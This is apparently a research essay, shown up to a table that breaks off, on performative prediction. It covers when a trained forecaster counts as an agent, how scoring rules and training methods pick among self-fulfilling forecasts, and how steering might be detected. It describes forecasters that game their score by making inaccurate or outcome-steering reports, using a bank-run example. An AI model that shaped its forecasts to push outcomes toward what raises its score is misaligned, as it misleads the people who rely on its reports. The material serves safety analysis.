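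The report again responds to the scoring rule. D now has two children, so to cut it off, depositors must ignore the newspaper and the score must not depend on the report. The forecaster's announcement then has no effect on its score, and the report stops responding to the scoring rule. The edge from M(S) is terminal, as it was for rain, but the edge from M(Y) isn't, because a forecaster scored by coin toss would stop adapting to depositors' reactions.

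If we make only the first change, so that depositors ignore the newspaper but the score still rewards accuracy, the case is the same as the rain forecaster's, where the report does respond to the scoring rule. The response that gives D its label therefore doesn't depend on any influence over the outcome. The labels are the same in both graphs, and the definition counts a forecaster together with its training as an agent even when its forecasts influence only its own score.

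A scored forecaster counts as an agent under the definition because its score is a consequence of its report and training selects reports for that consequence. The definition requires nothing more, which makes it very easy to meet. Even a straight line fitted to data by least squares would qualify, because switching to another measure of error generally gives a different line.

Other accounts require more. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the causal definition but lists three conditions for what it calls functional agency. One is an outcome model, the capacity to represent how actions relate to outcomes. The rain forecaster may well lack this, since it can learn everything it needs about rain without representing any effect of its own reports. *Agency from a causal perspective*, which shares three authors (MacDermott, Richens and Everitt) with *Discovering Agents*, interprets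 agency as acting as if trying to direct the world in some particular direction. It would be a stretch to describe the rain forecaster that way, since it directs only a number in its own training records.

### A predictor that the paper labels as a decision-maker

One of Kenton and colleagues' examples supports the verdict on scored forecasters. In actor-critic learning, a common design for reinforcement learning, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts how much reward each action would bring. The critic outputs a list Q, with one predicted reward for each action. The actor receives the list and chooses an action A, which affects the state of the environment, and the state determines the reward R. The actor's goal is to maximize Q(A), the predicted reward for the chosen action, so it chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic's goal is to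 maximize −(R − Q(A))², which is highest when the prediction matches the reward.

The algorithms label the critic's output a decision, even though the critic only makes predictions and its goal is a squared-error score much like a forecaster's. The critic adapts if the environment responds differently to actions, because different predictions are then accurate. The actor doesn't adapt as long as the critic's rule stays fixed, because it chooses actions using only the critic's ratings. The second algorithm assigns the two to separate agents because no terminal edges connect them.

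Like the newspaper's forecaster, the critic also makes predictions that affect which action the actor takes, and so which reward arrives. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 0 or 4 with equal probability. An accurate critic predicts 1 for the safe action and 2 for the risky one, so the actor takes the risky action and the expected squared error is 4. A critic that predicted 1 and 0 would lead the actor to the safe action and have no error, because the actor would never test the false prediction about the risky one. Kenton and colleagues don't draw this conclusion from their example, though it follows from the goals and arrows in their diagram. Training might not produce such a critic, and an actor that sometimes tried actions at random would expose the false prediction.

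They use the example to correct a different mistake. In 2019, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned diagrams of this kind because one that seemed reasonable didn't show the actor as an agent. In that diagram, the only decision is the critic's, and neither the state nor the reward lies on the path from that decision to the critic's goal. A reader would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward, although the purpose of the whole system is to obtain reward. A coarser diagram, with only some of the variables and a single agent, avoids this error.

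So the goals of the parts can be a poor guide to what they do together. Neither the critic nor the actor has the reward as its goal, yet between them they push the environment towards states with high reward. A newspaper's forecaster and readers could likewise cause bank runs that neither had as a goal, and we couldn't tell this from the forecaster's label.

### Leaving out the score

The labels so far depend on having S in the model. Suppose a modeller is interested only in the report and the run, and draws a graph with only D, Y and an arrow from D to Y. The forecaster's training, including the score, is unchanged, but the score no longer appears in the graph.

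M(D) responds to M(Y), because a forecaster that learns about a change in depositors' reactions changes its report. Y has no children in this smaller graph, so the edge passes the first test. For the second test, we cut D off from Y by making depositors ignore the newspaper, so that the probability of a run is the same whatever the paper prints. If we then raise that probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the trained report also goes from 0.1 to 0.4, because the score, which the diagram omits, still rewards accuracy. The report still responds to M(Y) when it can no longer influence Y, so the edge isn't terminal. There is no other candidate, so the algorithms find no agent.

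| Variables in the model | Does D affect Y? | Terminal edge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, Y and S | no | M(S) to M(D) | D is a decision with goal S |
| D, Y and S | yes | M(S) to M(D) | D is a decision with goal S |
| D and S | either | M(S) to M(D) | D is a decision with goal S |
| D and Y | no | none | no agent |
| D and Y | yes | none | no agent |

Removing the score from the model always changes whether the forecaster counts as an agent under the definition. Removing the outcome has no effect, and neither does adding or removing the report's influence on the outcome.

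This result conflicts with Kenton and colleagues' rule that when a utility variable is omitted, its direct causes become utilities instead. Y is a direct cause of S, so the rule implies that Y should become the forecaster's utility when S is omitted. The rule works in their thermometer example because the blueprint affects correctness only through the thermometer. If the blueprint no longer affected the thermometer, the designer would have no reason to adapt the blueprint to anything.

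The report D affects the score S both through the outcome Y and directly, because the score compares the report with the outcome. Cutting D off from Y removes only the first effect. The rule about omitted utilities therefore seems to hold only when the decision influences the missing utility entirely through variables in the model. The bank-run forecaster also appears to meet all four of Kenton and colleagues' conditions for finding a decision. The outcome lies on a path from the report to the score, it matters to the forecaster's behaviour, and the experimenter can change it in ways that the forecaster can learn about.

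The test's stated purpose is to find out whether a variable still responds when it has no downstream effect. Comparing several levels of risk, all independent of the report, is closer to that purpose than an alternative reading that would rescue the rule. On the alternative reading, when the variable under test is a child of D, cutting D off from it fixes its mechanism completely, leaving nothing to vary. The edge from M(Y) would then pass by default, and Y would be the forecaster's goal. But the second test could then never exclude a direct effect of D, even when the report was plainly only following the facts. It would also be strange to count Y as the goal, since a forecaster trained for accuracy has no stake in bank runs as such.

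Leaving out the score reduces the number of agents in this example from one to none. In the comments on the summary post by Kenton and colleagues, Kenton wrote that he had no results on merging or dropping variables, but expected it to affect the number of agents and the labels, not whether the algorithms find any agency at all. The example instead fits Abel and colleagues' view that agency depends on the modeller's frame.

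A modeller could reasonably leave out the score. When a newspaper uses a trained forecasting system, often nobody calculates a score, and the report and the outcome are the only variables anyone can observe. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues describe the utility of such a system as a kind of fiction, but they think the reward can still be drawn in the diagram because the system acts as if it were optimising the reward it had during training. Kenton and colleagues' advice on choosing variables would let a modeller include the score during training, when someone measures it, but perhaps not afterwards.

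### Reactions that arrive through the data

Even with the score included, a diagram can leave out how a forecaster depends on the people who read its forecasts. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a recommender system, which may push users towards more extreme views because people with extreme views are more predictable and so easier to supply with content they will click on. In 2021, Everitt and others proposed removing this incentive by rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. The predictions come from a model of the user's opinions before the recommendations influenced them.

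In the diagram of this proposal, the recommendation affects the user's later opinions, but those opinions have no arrow to the reward, so the original analysis concluded that the system had no incentive to control them. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether it has one depends on where the user model came from. If its developers built it from records of past users, those records show what people clicked on after earlier recommendations had influenced them. If people had reacted differently to recommendations, the records would have been different, which would have changed the predicted clicks and therefore the recommender that training produced.

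This dependence is a chain of mechanisms. How opinions respond to recommendations affects how the system calculates predicted clicks, which affects what it recommends. The ordinary diagram of decisions and utilities doesn't show links between mechanisms, so a system with this chain and one without it can have the same diagram. Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysis based on such diagrams is reliable only when nothing except decisions has a mechanism that depends on other mechanisms. Everitt and others probably had in mind a different way of obtaining the predictions that would avoid the chain.

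A forecaster can have the same hidden dependence. Suppose a newspaper trains its program on an archive of past forecasts and outcomes and never scores its current forecasts. In the archive, the newspaper always printed a 0.9 chance of a bank run, depositors panicked, and runs followed nine times in ten. A program trained for accuracy on these records will report 0.9. If depositors had always ignored the forecasts, and runs had followed only one time in ten, the program would report 0.1. The program adapts to people's reactions, although no arrow leads from the current outcome to its score.

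Kenton and colleagues interpret the chain in the recommender as a sign that the system influences people in a goal-directed way. The archive example suggests more caution, because its program learned what tended to follow earlier forecasts, and its training never rewarded a forecast for having an effect. The rain forecaster adapted to the frequency of rain in much the same way. A chain of mechanisms shows that a system depends on people's reactions, but it isn't the same as a terminal edge, and it can come from tracking alone. If the newspaper kept adding new outcomes and retraining the archive program, the program's reports would affect the data behind its later scores, and the diagram would need arrows for that influence.

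### Aiming at a score and aiming at an outcome

Whether a forecaster counts as an agent under the definition depends on whether the causal model includes its score, not on whether its forecast influences the outcome. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the forecaster chooses its forecast to improve its score by influencing the outcome. A forecaster can improve its score by matching the outcome better or by making the outcome easier to match, and only the second gives it a reason to steer the outcome.

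For the quadratic score we can separate the two. Once the outcome's probability is f(p) instead of a fixed q, the slope of the expected score becomes

4(f(p) − p) + (4p − 2)f′(p)

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. The first term comes from matching and is zero at every fixed point. The second comes from influence, and it disappears if nobody reacts, because f′(p) is then zero. At the three accurate reports in the bank-run example, the terms are as follows:

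| Report p | From matching | From influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.02 |

A forecaster that responds only to the first term has no reason to change any of these three reports, but one that responds to both terms will change them all. From 0.1, it can raise its expected score to about 0.84 by lowering its report to 0.03, and from 0.9 it can raise its expected score by reporting 1. Both forecasters have S as their goal and get the same labels from the algorithms, but only the second uses its reports to raise the score by influencing the outcome. A forecaster that issues only accurate reports can also do this if it chooses 0.1 or 0.9 over 0.6 because they make the outcome more predictable.

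Even then, the forecaster's goal is its score. It makes a run more likely only when a run is easier to predict than calm, and it would make calm more likely if depositors' reactions made calm easier to predict. By contrast, the newspaper program that searches the self-consistent figures for the one most likely to keep the bank open uses its reports to bring about a particular outcome.

The definition can miss this second program altogether, because the program's commitment to accuracy hides its goal. In a model with only the report and the run, the program looks like the scored forecaster with its score left out. Once depositors ignore the newspaper, only one figure is accurate, and the program prints it. Its report still follows the risk of a run after losing its influence, so the edge from M(Y) fails the second test and the definition finds no agent.

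To identify the program's goal, we add a variable B for whether the bank stays open. Normally a run closes the bank, and the program prints 0.1. Suppose instead that the government rescued only banks that had suffered runs, and that this bank would fail without a rescue. Given this information, the program would print 0.9. If depositors ignored the newspaper, only one figure would be accurate, and the program would print it whatever the rescue policy. The edge from M(B) to M(D) is therefore terminal, and the bank's survival is the program's goal. A forecaster that aimed only at its score would print the same figure with or without the rescue policy, provided depositors reacted to each figure as before.

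## How one self-consistent forecast comes to be chosen

Most forecasters have no instructions for choosing among several accurate forecasts, so the procedure they use determines which forecast they report. In the bank-run example, the accurate forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Different procedures applied to the same depositors produce different forecasts from this set, and some produce an inaccurate one.

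### Retraining on what happened

The simplest procedure is to print a figure, record how often runs follow, and print that frequency next time. If the newspaper covers enough similar banks, each round replaces the report p with f(p). Two starting points not far apart lead to very different places:

| Round | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.718 |
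| 2 | 0.446 | 0.738 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.880 |

Near a fixed point of f, each round multiplies a small error by roughly the slope of f at that point. The slope is 0.4 at 0.1, 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9, so an error of 0.01 shrinks to 0.004 near 0.1 and to 0.0064 near 0.9, but grows to about 0.012 near 0.6. The fixed points at 0.1 and 0.9 are therefore stable, and the one at 0.6 is unstable. Any start below 0.6 leads to 0.1 and any start above it leads to 0.9. A newspaper that began at exactly 0.6 would stay there only until something disturbed it.

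The starting figure might be last year's number or an editor's guess. Luck can also affect which self-consistent forecast is chosen. Suppose the report is 0.58 and the newspaper retrains on only 100 banks. On average 57.5 of them suffer runs, but about a quarter of the time more than 60 do, and the next report is then on the other side of the dividing line.

The score does not determine which fixed point retraining reaches. Suppose depositors reacted slightly differently, so that the last bracket in f were (p − 0.8) and the fixed points were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. Retraining from 0.7 would still end at 0.8, even though an accurate report of 0.8 has an expected quadratic score of only 0.68, against 0.82 for an accurate report of 0.1.

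### Gradients that leave out the readers

Most machine-learning systems adjust their reports in small steps instead of jumping to the observed frequency. After each outcome, the training program makes a small change to the model that would have improved its score on that outcome. At a report of 0.7, the slope of the quadratic score is 1.2 if a run happens and −2.8 if it doesn't. Runs follow this report with probability 0.718, so the average slope is 0.718 × 1.2 − 0.282 × 2.8 = 0.072, and the report rises slowly.

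That average is the matching part of the slope, 4(f(p) − p). It leaves out the influence part because the calculation treats the recorded outcome as fixed. A programmer can get the same effect with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as constant when calculating a slope. Ordinary training doesn't need one, because the depositors aren't part of the program and the software can't include their response to the forecast in the slope.

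Treutlein and Hudson argued in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that training of this kind leads to self-consistent forecasts. Their material became part of the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, which proves convergence near a fixed point when people's reactions there are weak enough. For the bank-run function, the stable points and the dividing line at 0.6 are the same as before, but convergence is slower. With a step size of 0.05, each step cuts a small error to 88% of its size near 0.1 and to about 93% near 0.9, but enlarges it by 4.5% near 0.6.

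Small steps help when people react strongly against a forecast. If the slope of f at its fixed point were −1.5, full retraining would overshoot by more each time, but steps of 0.05 would halve the error each time.

Regret minimization and prediction markets can also leave out a forecaster's influence on outcomes. A forecaster's regret is the difference between its total score and that of an ideal rival. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a rival who sees each report and knows how people will react to it, but whose own reports don't affect the outcome. They show that the forecaster's average regret goes to zero in the long run only if its average error does too. If the rival's reports brought about their own outcomes, low regret would instead require the forecaster to make the best-scoring report. They also find that a prediction market settles close to a fixed point when each trader has little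 weight in it, because a small trader can hardly profit from the price's effect on events.

Oesterheld and colleagues think forecasters of this kind are probably safer than ones that maximize their score, because the choice of fixed point depends on where training began and serves no goal. This seems right about goals, but a newspaper whose forecast settles at 0.9 because it started at 0.7 causes as many bank runs as one that publishes 0.9 in order to cause them.

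### The report with the best score

A forecast's influence on the outcome affects training as soon as the procedure compares reports by the scores they actually receive. Suppose the newspaper prints figures at random for a few years, averages the score for each figure, and from then on prints the figure with the highest average. It can do this without any theory of how depositors behave. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a learned table of scores would have the same effect, as would policy gradients, a standard reinforcement-learning method that makes reports more likely if they received high scores.

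The bank-run function gives these results, where a smaller squared error is better and a log score closer to zero is better:

| Report p | Probability of a run | Expected squared error | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 | −0.316 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.090 | −0.325 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.240 | −0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.090 | −0.325 |
| 0.97 | 0.936 | 0.061 | −0.252 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 | −∞ |

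The quadratic score again favours the inaccurate report of 1. Under the logarithmic score, that report would incur an infinite penalty after a single week without a run. The best report under that score is about 0.973, and a run follows it with probability 0.937.

A forecaster trained in small steps to improve its score can still get stuck, even when the training accounts for the forecast's influence on the outcome. Under the quadratic score, it ends near 0.03 if it starts below about 0.516 and at 1 if it starts above. When training ignores influence, the dividing line is 0.6, so the two kinds of training move a forecast that starts between 0.516 and 0.6 in opposite directions. At 0.55, the matching part of the score's slope is −0.05 and the influence part is 0.25. A forecaster that responds only to the matching part moves down towards a calm bank, while one that responds to both moves up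 towards a near-certain run.

### How wrong the best report is

At a fixed point, only the influence part of the slope remains. For the quadratic score this part is (4p − 2)f′(p), so a fixed point between 0 and 1 can have the best score only if p = 0.5 or people's reaction is flat at that point, and either would be a coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for any number of outcomes and any sufficiently smooth, strictly proper score. If we draw the reaction function at random from a suitably smooth family, the probability that an accurate report is also the best-scoring one is zero.

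The theorem covers only reports that give every outcome a probability above zero. If reporting a probability of 1 for collapse made collapse certain, that report would be accurate and earn the highest possible score.

A weak or dampened reaction doesn't ensure honest reports either. For every strictly proper score and every fixed point between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a reaction function that has only that fixed point but gives some other report a higher expected score. In their construction, the outcome's probability moves almost as much as the report does. For example, if a report of p makes the probability f(p) = 0.9p + 0.06, only a report of 0.6 is accurate, and its expected quadratic score is 0.52. A report of 1 raises the probability to 0.96 and has an expected score of 0.92.

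They also bound the error. For a yes-or-no event and the quadratic score, the bound says that the best report differs from the resulting probability by at most |f′(p)| × |p − 0.5|. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the two sides are equal, and setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives the direction as well:

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 0.5)

When people follow the forecast, f′(p) is positive and the highest-scoring report is further from 0.5 than the true probability. When people react against the forecast, the highest-scoring report is too close to 0.5. Suppose drivers avoid a road when heavy traffic is predicted, so that the probability of a jam is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. The accurate forecast is 0.6, but a forecaster maximizing its expected quadratic score would report 0.575, and a jam would then happen with probability 0.6125.

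The size of the error depends on the scoring rule. If L is the steepest slope of f, the best report can be off by up to L/2 under the quadratic score but only by about 0.22L under the logarithmic score.

To measure how large such errors can be, Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with the quadratic score and linear reaction functions. With two outcomes, the worst errors reached the theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5. At a slope of 0.5, that limit is 25 percentage points. They then simulated 1,000 random reaction functions for five outcomes. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the best report and the true distribution was 0.100, roughly what results from putting one outcome seven points too high and another seven points too low. A quarter of the distances were above 0.138 and a quarter were below 0.042.

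In the simulations, the error correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from an even spread over the five outcomes (0.41) than with the strength of the forecaster's influence (about 0.31). A forecaster has more to gain from exaggerating if the accurate answer is already lopsided. Linear reaction functions almost always have a single fixed point, however, so the simulations measure how inaccurate an optimising forecaster would be, but not which of several accurate reports it would favour.

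### Accuracy bought with the scoring rule

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that if we know the steepest slope L, we can choose a scoring rule that keeps the highest-scoring report as close to the truth as we like. Their rule makes the penalty for a small misreport grow exponentially with the probability p, for example in proportion to e^(Kp). The formula for the best report then limits the error to L/K.

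Keeping the error small requires stakes that vary enormously across probabilities. In the bank-run example, L is about 1.245, so keeping the error within five percentage points requires K to be about 25, and a misreport near 2/3 is then penalized over 60 times as heavily as the same misreport near 1/2. Keeping it within one point requires K to be about 125, which raises the ratio to about a billion. Training on such a score would give a model almost no incentive to get probabilities near 1/2 right. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially, and that with three outcomes no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

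Even an accurate forecaster would have to choose between fixed points. Under any strictly proper score, the expected score of an accurate report is a convex function of the report (its graph curves upwards). For a yes-or-no event, the fixed point with the best expected score must therefore be the one with either the lowest or the highest probability. The quadratic score gives 0.1 and 0.9 the same expected score. Under the exponential rule, honest reports score higher as p rises, so a forecaster rewarded by it would prefer to announce 0.9 and bring about the run. A mirror-image rule, under which honest reports score higher as p falls, would make it prefer 0.1. Whoever picks the scoring rule therefore also picks whether a run is likely, quite possibly without noticing.

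This affects how much we can learn from a forecaster's accuracy record. A forecaster that freely maximizes its score will often give reports that are slightly wrong in a direction that raises its score. Someone who knows roughly how the public reacts can look for that pattern. With the logarithmic score in the bank-run example, the gap between 0.973 and 0.937 reaches twice its standard error only after about 190 comparable forecasts. A forecaster that chooses the best-scoring report from among the accurate ones does not produce this pattern.

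### Selection by results

Developers usually train several models and keep the best. What this does depends on the data they use for the comparison. Take three candidates that always report 0.1, 0.9 and 1, and an archive from a time when the newspaper printed 0.1 and runs were rare:

| Candidate's report | Squared error on the archive | Squared error on outcomes its own reports produce |
|---|---|---|
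| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.054 |

The first candidate scores best on the archive by a wide margin, because its forecasts match what happened. If the developers instead run each candidate in its own city and compare results, the candidate that scored worst on the archive scores best. Nobody has calculated anything about depositors, and every candidate may have learned by a method that ignores its influence.

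Selection outside the training process can get round the stop-gradient. Following work by Krueger and others on hidden incentives, Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an automated search that selects learning algorithms by their total score. Such a search would favour algorithms that exploit their influence, even if the designers had written the inner training to avoid this. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, a paper on scoring several forecasters against one another, includes economic competition among these pressures. If readers buy the newspaper with the best record, competition for sales can favour newspapers that exploit their influence.

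How much this matters depends on how varied the candidates are and how long the contest lasts. Each candidate must make roughly 340 forecasts before the difference between 0.09 and 0.054 is twice its standard error, so luck would mostly decide a short contest. If all the candidates came from training that ignores influence, none would report 1, and those at 0.1 and 0.9 would tie. But with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, candidates would settle at 0.1 or 0.8 depending on where they started, and a contest between deployed models would favour 0.1 for its better score. The result is an accurate forecast selected because it is easy to get right, which *Predictors as Agents* originally predicted. Gradient training alone doesn't produce this result, as the post's author later accepted, but gradient training followed by a contest can.

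### Search inside the model

A capable model might work out what different reports would lead to before giving one. It could do this in several ways that look alike from outside. It might start from 0.5, correct the figure in its own calculations as the retrained newspaper does in public, and print 0.1 on the first day. It might find all three fixed points and compare them. Or it might look only for the report with the best expected score, which would lead it to 1.

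Oesterheld and colleagues describe the first possibility as a game between two parts of the model. One part chooses a report to match the model's current belief about the outcome, and the other adjusts the belief to fit the report. The game is in equilibrium when neither part can do better by changing its choice, which happens at every fixed point, including 0.6. The rules don't select among these points. If the reporting part instead moves first and accounts for how the belief will adjust, the result is the best-scoring report.

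Training may not determine which kind of model developers get. On historical records, where the model's reports can't change the outcome, honest matching and score maximization give the same answers and so earn the same scores. One way a forecaster could come to exploit its influence, according to Hudson, is for developers to train it entirely on the past and then use it where it knows people will react. A matching model would then report 0.1 or 0.9, and a maximizing model would report 1. Hudson also mentions that future systems may not be produced by gradient training, in which case the argument about stop-gradients wouldn't apply.

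### The Predict-O-Matic dispute

In 2019 the AI researcher Abram Demski wrote a story about a fictional forecasting machine called the Predict-O-Matic, and readers argued over whether such a machine would produce self-fulfilling prophecies. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that by default it wouldn't look for them. He compared the machine with a stock analyst who is about to write that a company's shares will still be overvalued in a month. The analyst realises that the column will make investors sell, drops it, and searches for one that will remain true after people have read it. A program that merely turns data into predictions doesn't perform this extra search. In his view the machine would treat itself like any other object, and it couldn't use its own forecast as an input while still working it out.

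The commenter evhub thought this separation wouldn't last. A model whose description of the world was detailed enough to include the model itself would hold the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes predictions and once in the description of that machinery. Training favours simple models, so it would tend to merge the two. John_Maxwell replied that a model can easily predict its own behaviour without representing that behaviour as its own.

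Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, attributed much of the disagreement to how the model is trained. He agreed that a machine trained on a fixed archive of outcomes would probably ignore its own influence. But if developers let it forecast the future and score it on what follows, he expected training to favour models that find fixed points, because their predictions come true. John_Maxwell answered that this was closer to reinforcement learning than to the design he had in mind. The calculations above suggest that Finnveden's second case should be split by training method. Gradient training still treats each live outcome as fixed, so scoring on live outcomes isn't enough to make a model search for fixed points. A learner that tries random changes and keeps whatever scores well does respond to its influence on outcomes, but in the bank-run example it would move past the fixed point at 0.9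 to the inaccurate report of 1.

Demski questioned the line between searching for a fixed point and drifting into one. He agreed that it matters a great deal whether a system explicitly makes its prediction a fixed point, because then something has to select which prediction comes true, even if only a random draw. But he imagined a person who often does what the machine predicts and keeps asking it what he will do next. The predictions make him a little more regular, the machine learns the regular patterns, especially the ones that work well as suggestions, and he becomes more regular still. Together they reach a fixed point without either of them searching for it. If the machine learns to anticipate this process, it will skip ahead, and some of the convergence will happen within its own calculations. Demski granted that this isn't formally a search and comes with much weaker guarantees.

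Vanessa Kosoy gave a simple model of how a predictor can lock in to one forecast. Each round, a machine predicts A or B at random, in proportion to the probability it assigns to each. It calculates these probabilities as if its predictions had no effect. When it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time and B happens otherwise, but when it predicts B, B always happens. If the machine predicts B with frequency b, B occurs with frequency b + 0.01(1 − b), which is slightly more than b. The machine raises its estimate to match, so it predicts B more often, and eventually it predicts only B.

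The machine always predicts B because that is the only policy whose frequencies match the outcomes it produces, though it may look as if the machine picked the more reliable prophecy. If predictions of B came true only 90% of the time, the matching frequency of B would be 1/11, and the machine would settle there and mostly predict A. Its behaviour changes with how reliable each prophecy is, but only because a different frequency has become accurate, so this is still tracking.

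The gradual and sudden versions can be the same process at different speeds. The newspaper whose forecast slides from 0.5 to 0.1 over months and the program that computes that slide overnight both end at 0.1 because they began at 0.5. To that extent, Demski is right that moving the convergence inside the machine changes little. A program that lists the fixed points and ranks them works differently, and John_Maxwell has a point that such ranking needs its own machinery or selection pressure. If both programs start at 0.7 instead, the sliding one moves to 0.9, while the ranking one still outputs the fixed point it ranked first.

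Another comment, by a user called Bunthut, shows how a machine could imitate such a ranking without having one. John_Maxwell had suggested that the machine might use a rough description of itself, based on its past record, instead of simulating itself in detail. Bunthut supposed that the description was "this box makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips". To forecast anything that depends on its own forecast, the machine would work out what a box of that kind would announce. That announcement would be self-fulfilling and therefore accurate, so the machine would make it. A newspaper program that described itself as a protector of banks would likewise print 0.1, depositors would stay calm, and the record would confirm the description. The program would aim only at accuracy, but its reports would match the bank's interests as long as it relied on that description.

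## Which changes in consequences reveal steering

Suppose depositors become more nervous, so that the lowest accurate report of a bank run rises from 0.1 to 0.2, while 0.6 and 0.9 stay accurate. If the newspaper kept printing 0.1, runs would follow 16% of the time. A newspaper that retrains on results would print 0.16, then 0.18, and settle at 0.2. It would adapt to a change in the effects of its reports, as an agent would under the causal definition, but only because 0.1 was no longer accurate.

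This is tracking, and it shows that the forecaster keeps up with the facts. Kenton and colleagues propose adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence, on the grounds that only a system that would adapt can be trying to influence something systematically. That makes adaptation necessary for steering, but not sufficient when a system's output describes the thing it influences. A forecaster can change its report because of what the report brings about or because the old report is no longer true. The mouse on the ice doesn't raise this difficulty, because going left is neither true nor false, and the mouse's only reason to change direction is where that direction leads.

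The distance the report moves may suggest steering. An accurate report of 0.2 has an expected quadratic score of 0.68, compared with 0.82 for 0.9, so a forecaster that chose the best-scoring accurate report would now report 0.9. But any honest forecaster must change its report once 0.1 is no longer accurate, and one that restarted its search from a random number could also reach 0.9. The move would be clearer evidence of steering if 0.1 had remained accurate, because the forecaster would not have needed to change its report.

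### What has to stay the same

However, a retrained newspaper may not end up reporting 0.1 even if that figure would still come true. Its final report depends on the reaction function and the starting figure, and a change in either can move it a long way.

Suppose the middle fixed point falls from 0.6 to 0.4, while 0.1 and 0.9 stay accurate. Before the change, the forecasts of a newspaper that started at 0.5 drifted down to 0.1. Now the newspaper prints 0.524 in the next round, and its forecasts climb to 0.9. They climb only because 0.5 is now above the middle fixed point, but an observer might conclude that the newspaper had switched from calming depositors to alarming them.

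The strength of people's reactions also affects where retraining leads. If the 1.5 in the bank-run function became 6, the same three reports would still be accurate, but the slope at 0.1 would be −1.4. Full retraining would then overshoot by more each time, and the newspaper's report would end up alternating between about 0.04 and 0.23 instead of settling at 0.1.

The figure from which a search starts can itself be a fact about the world. In Heitzig's startup example, the fixed points are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the slopes there are about 0.49, 1.17 and 0.79, so a search that starts below 0.8 ends at 0.1 and one that starts above it ends at 0.9. If the oracle gives no answer, the startup succeeds with probability 0.4. A search that starts from this baseline moves to 0.31, then 0.23, and ends at 0.1. If the baseline were 0.85, the same search would end at 0.9, even though the founder and her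 investors would react to every announced figure as before.

The safest approach is to change only what the forecaster would gain from each possible report, keeping the whole reaction function and the starting figure fixed. A report that comes from retraining depends only on that function and figure, so it will stay the same. A steering forecaster's report also depends on the gains, so it can change.

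### Why one event isn't enough

For a forecaster that cares about its score and reports only accurate figures, no such change exists as long as it forecasts a single yes-or-no event under a fixed scoring rule. The reason lies in a standard formula for proper scoring rules, which Oesterheld and colleagues use in most of their proofs. If the forecaster reports p and the true probability is q, its expected score is

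S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p)

where G is a convex function and g is its slope. At a fixed point q equals p, so the second term vanishes and only G(p) remains. For the quadratic score, G(p) = p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.82 at both 0.1 and 0.9.

G(p) has no terms for depositors, banks or governments. As long as a forecast of 0.1 remains accurate, its expected score is 0.82, whatever else happens after the newspaper prints it. An experimenter can therefore change the score at a fixed point only by moving the fixed point, which also changes the accurate answer.

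Moving a fixed point only slightly doesn't help much. Under the logarithmic score with natural logarithms, the expected loss (the negative of the expected score) is 0.325 nats at 0.1 and 0.347 nats at 0.11. A forecaster that compared losses exactly would switch to 0.9 because of that difference, but one with any noise in its estimates might not. A large difference requires moving the fixed points a long way, and the largest possible difference, 0.693 nats, requires one fixed point at 0.5 and the other at 0 or 1.

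A single event is enough to detect steering by a forecaster that also gives inaccurate reports. Suppose depositors' reactions level off, so that every report of 0.9 or more is followed by a run with probability 0.9. The fixed points are the same, and retraining from each starting figure still ends where it did before. But the expected quadratic score for reporting 1 falls from 0.892 to 0.80, and the best report is now about 0.03. A forecaster that maximizes its score without regard to accuracy would switch from predicting a certain run to predicting that there will almost certainly be no run. However, its inaccuracy might already have revealed the steering. A forecaster that chooses only among accurate reports is harder to detect because it makes no such errors.

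Another option is to change only the scoring rule. From any strictly proper rule, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a mirror image that treats a report of p as the original treats 1 − p. Under their exponential rule with K = 5, an accurate report of 0.9 scores about 55 times as much as an accurate report of 0.1, and the mirror image reverses the ratio. A forecaster that selected the best-scoring accurate report would therefore switch from 0.9 to 0.1 when the rule was mirrored. A retrained forecaster would not switch, because its next report is f(p) under any strictly proper rule. With small gradient steps, the rule affects the size of each step but not its direction.

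This separates the two kinds of forecaster by giving the forecaster a new goal, so the experimenter has to retrain it under each rule. It doesn't test a finished system whose goal came from earlier training. Testing such a system requires changing the consequences while keeping its goal the same.

### Swapping the consequences of a second event

The remedy is to let the report affect a second event as well. What follows is a constructed example.

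The newspaper's program now makes two forecasts. It reports p as the probability of a run and r as the probability of an event Z, that a light in a locked room will come on tonight. Depositors see p but not r, and they neither know nor care about the light. The program's score is the sum of its logarithmic scores on the two events. A machine reads p and controls the light in one of two ways:

- In condition A, the machine turns the light on for certain if p is above 0.6. Otherwise it tosses a fair coin.
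- In condition B, the machine tosses the coin if p is above 0.6. Otherwise it turns the light on for certain.

Depositors react in the same way in both conditions, so 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 remain the accurate reports of a run, and 0.6 remains the dividing line. An accurate forecast of a fair coin costs 0.693 nats, and an accurate forecast of a certainty costs nothing. The expected losses are as follows:

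| Accurate report of a run | Loss on the run | Total loss in A | Total loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|
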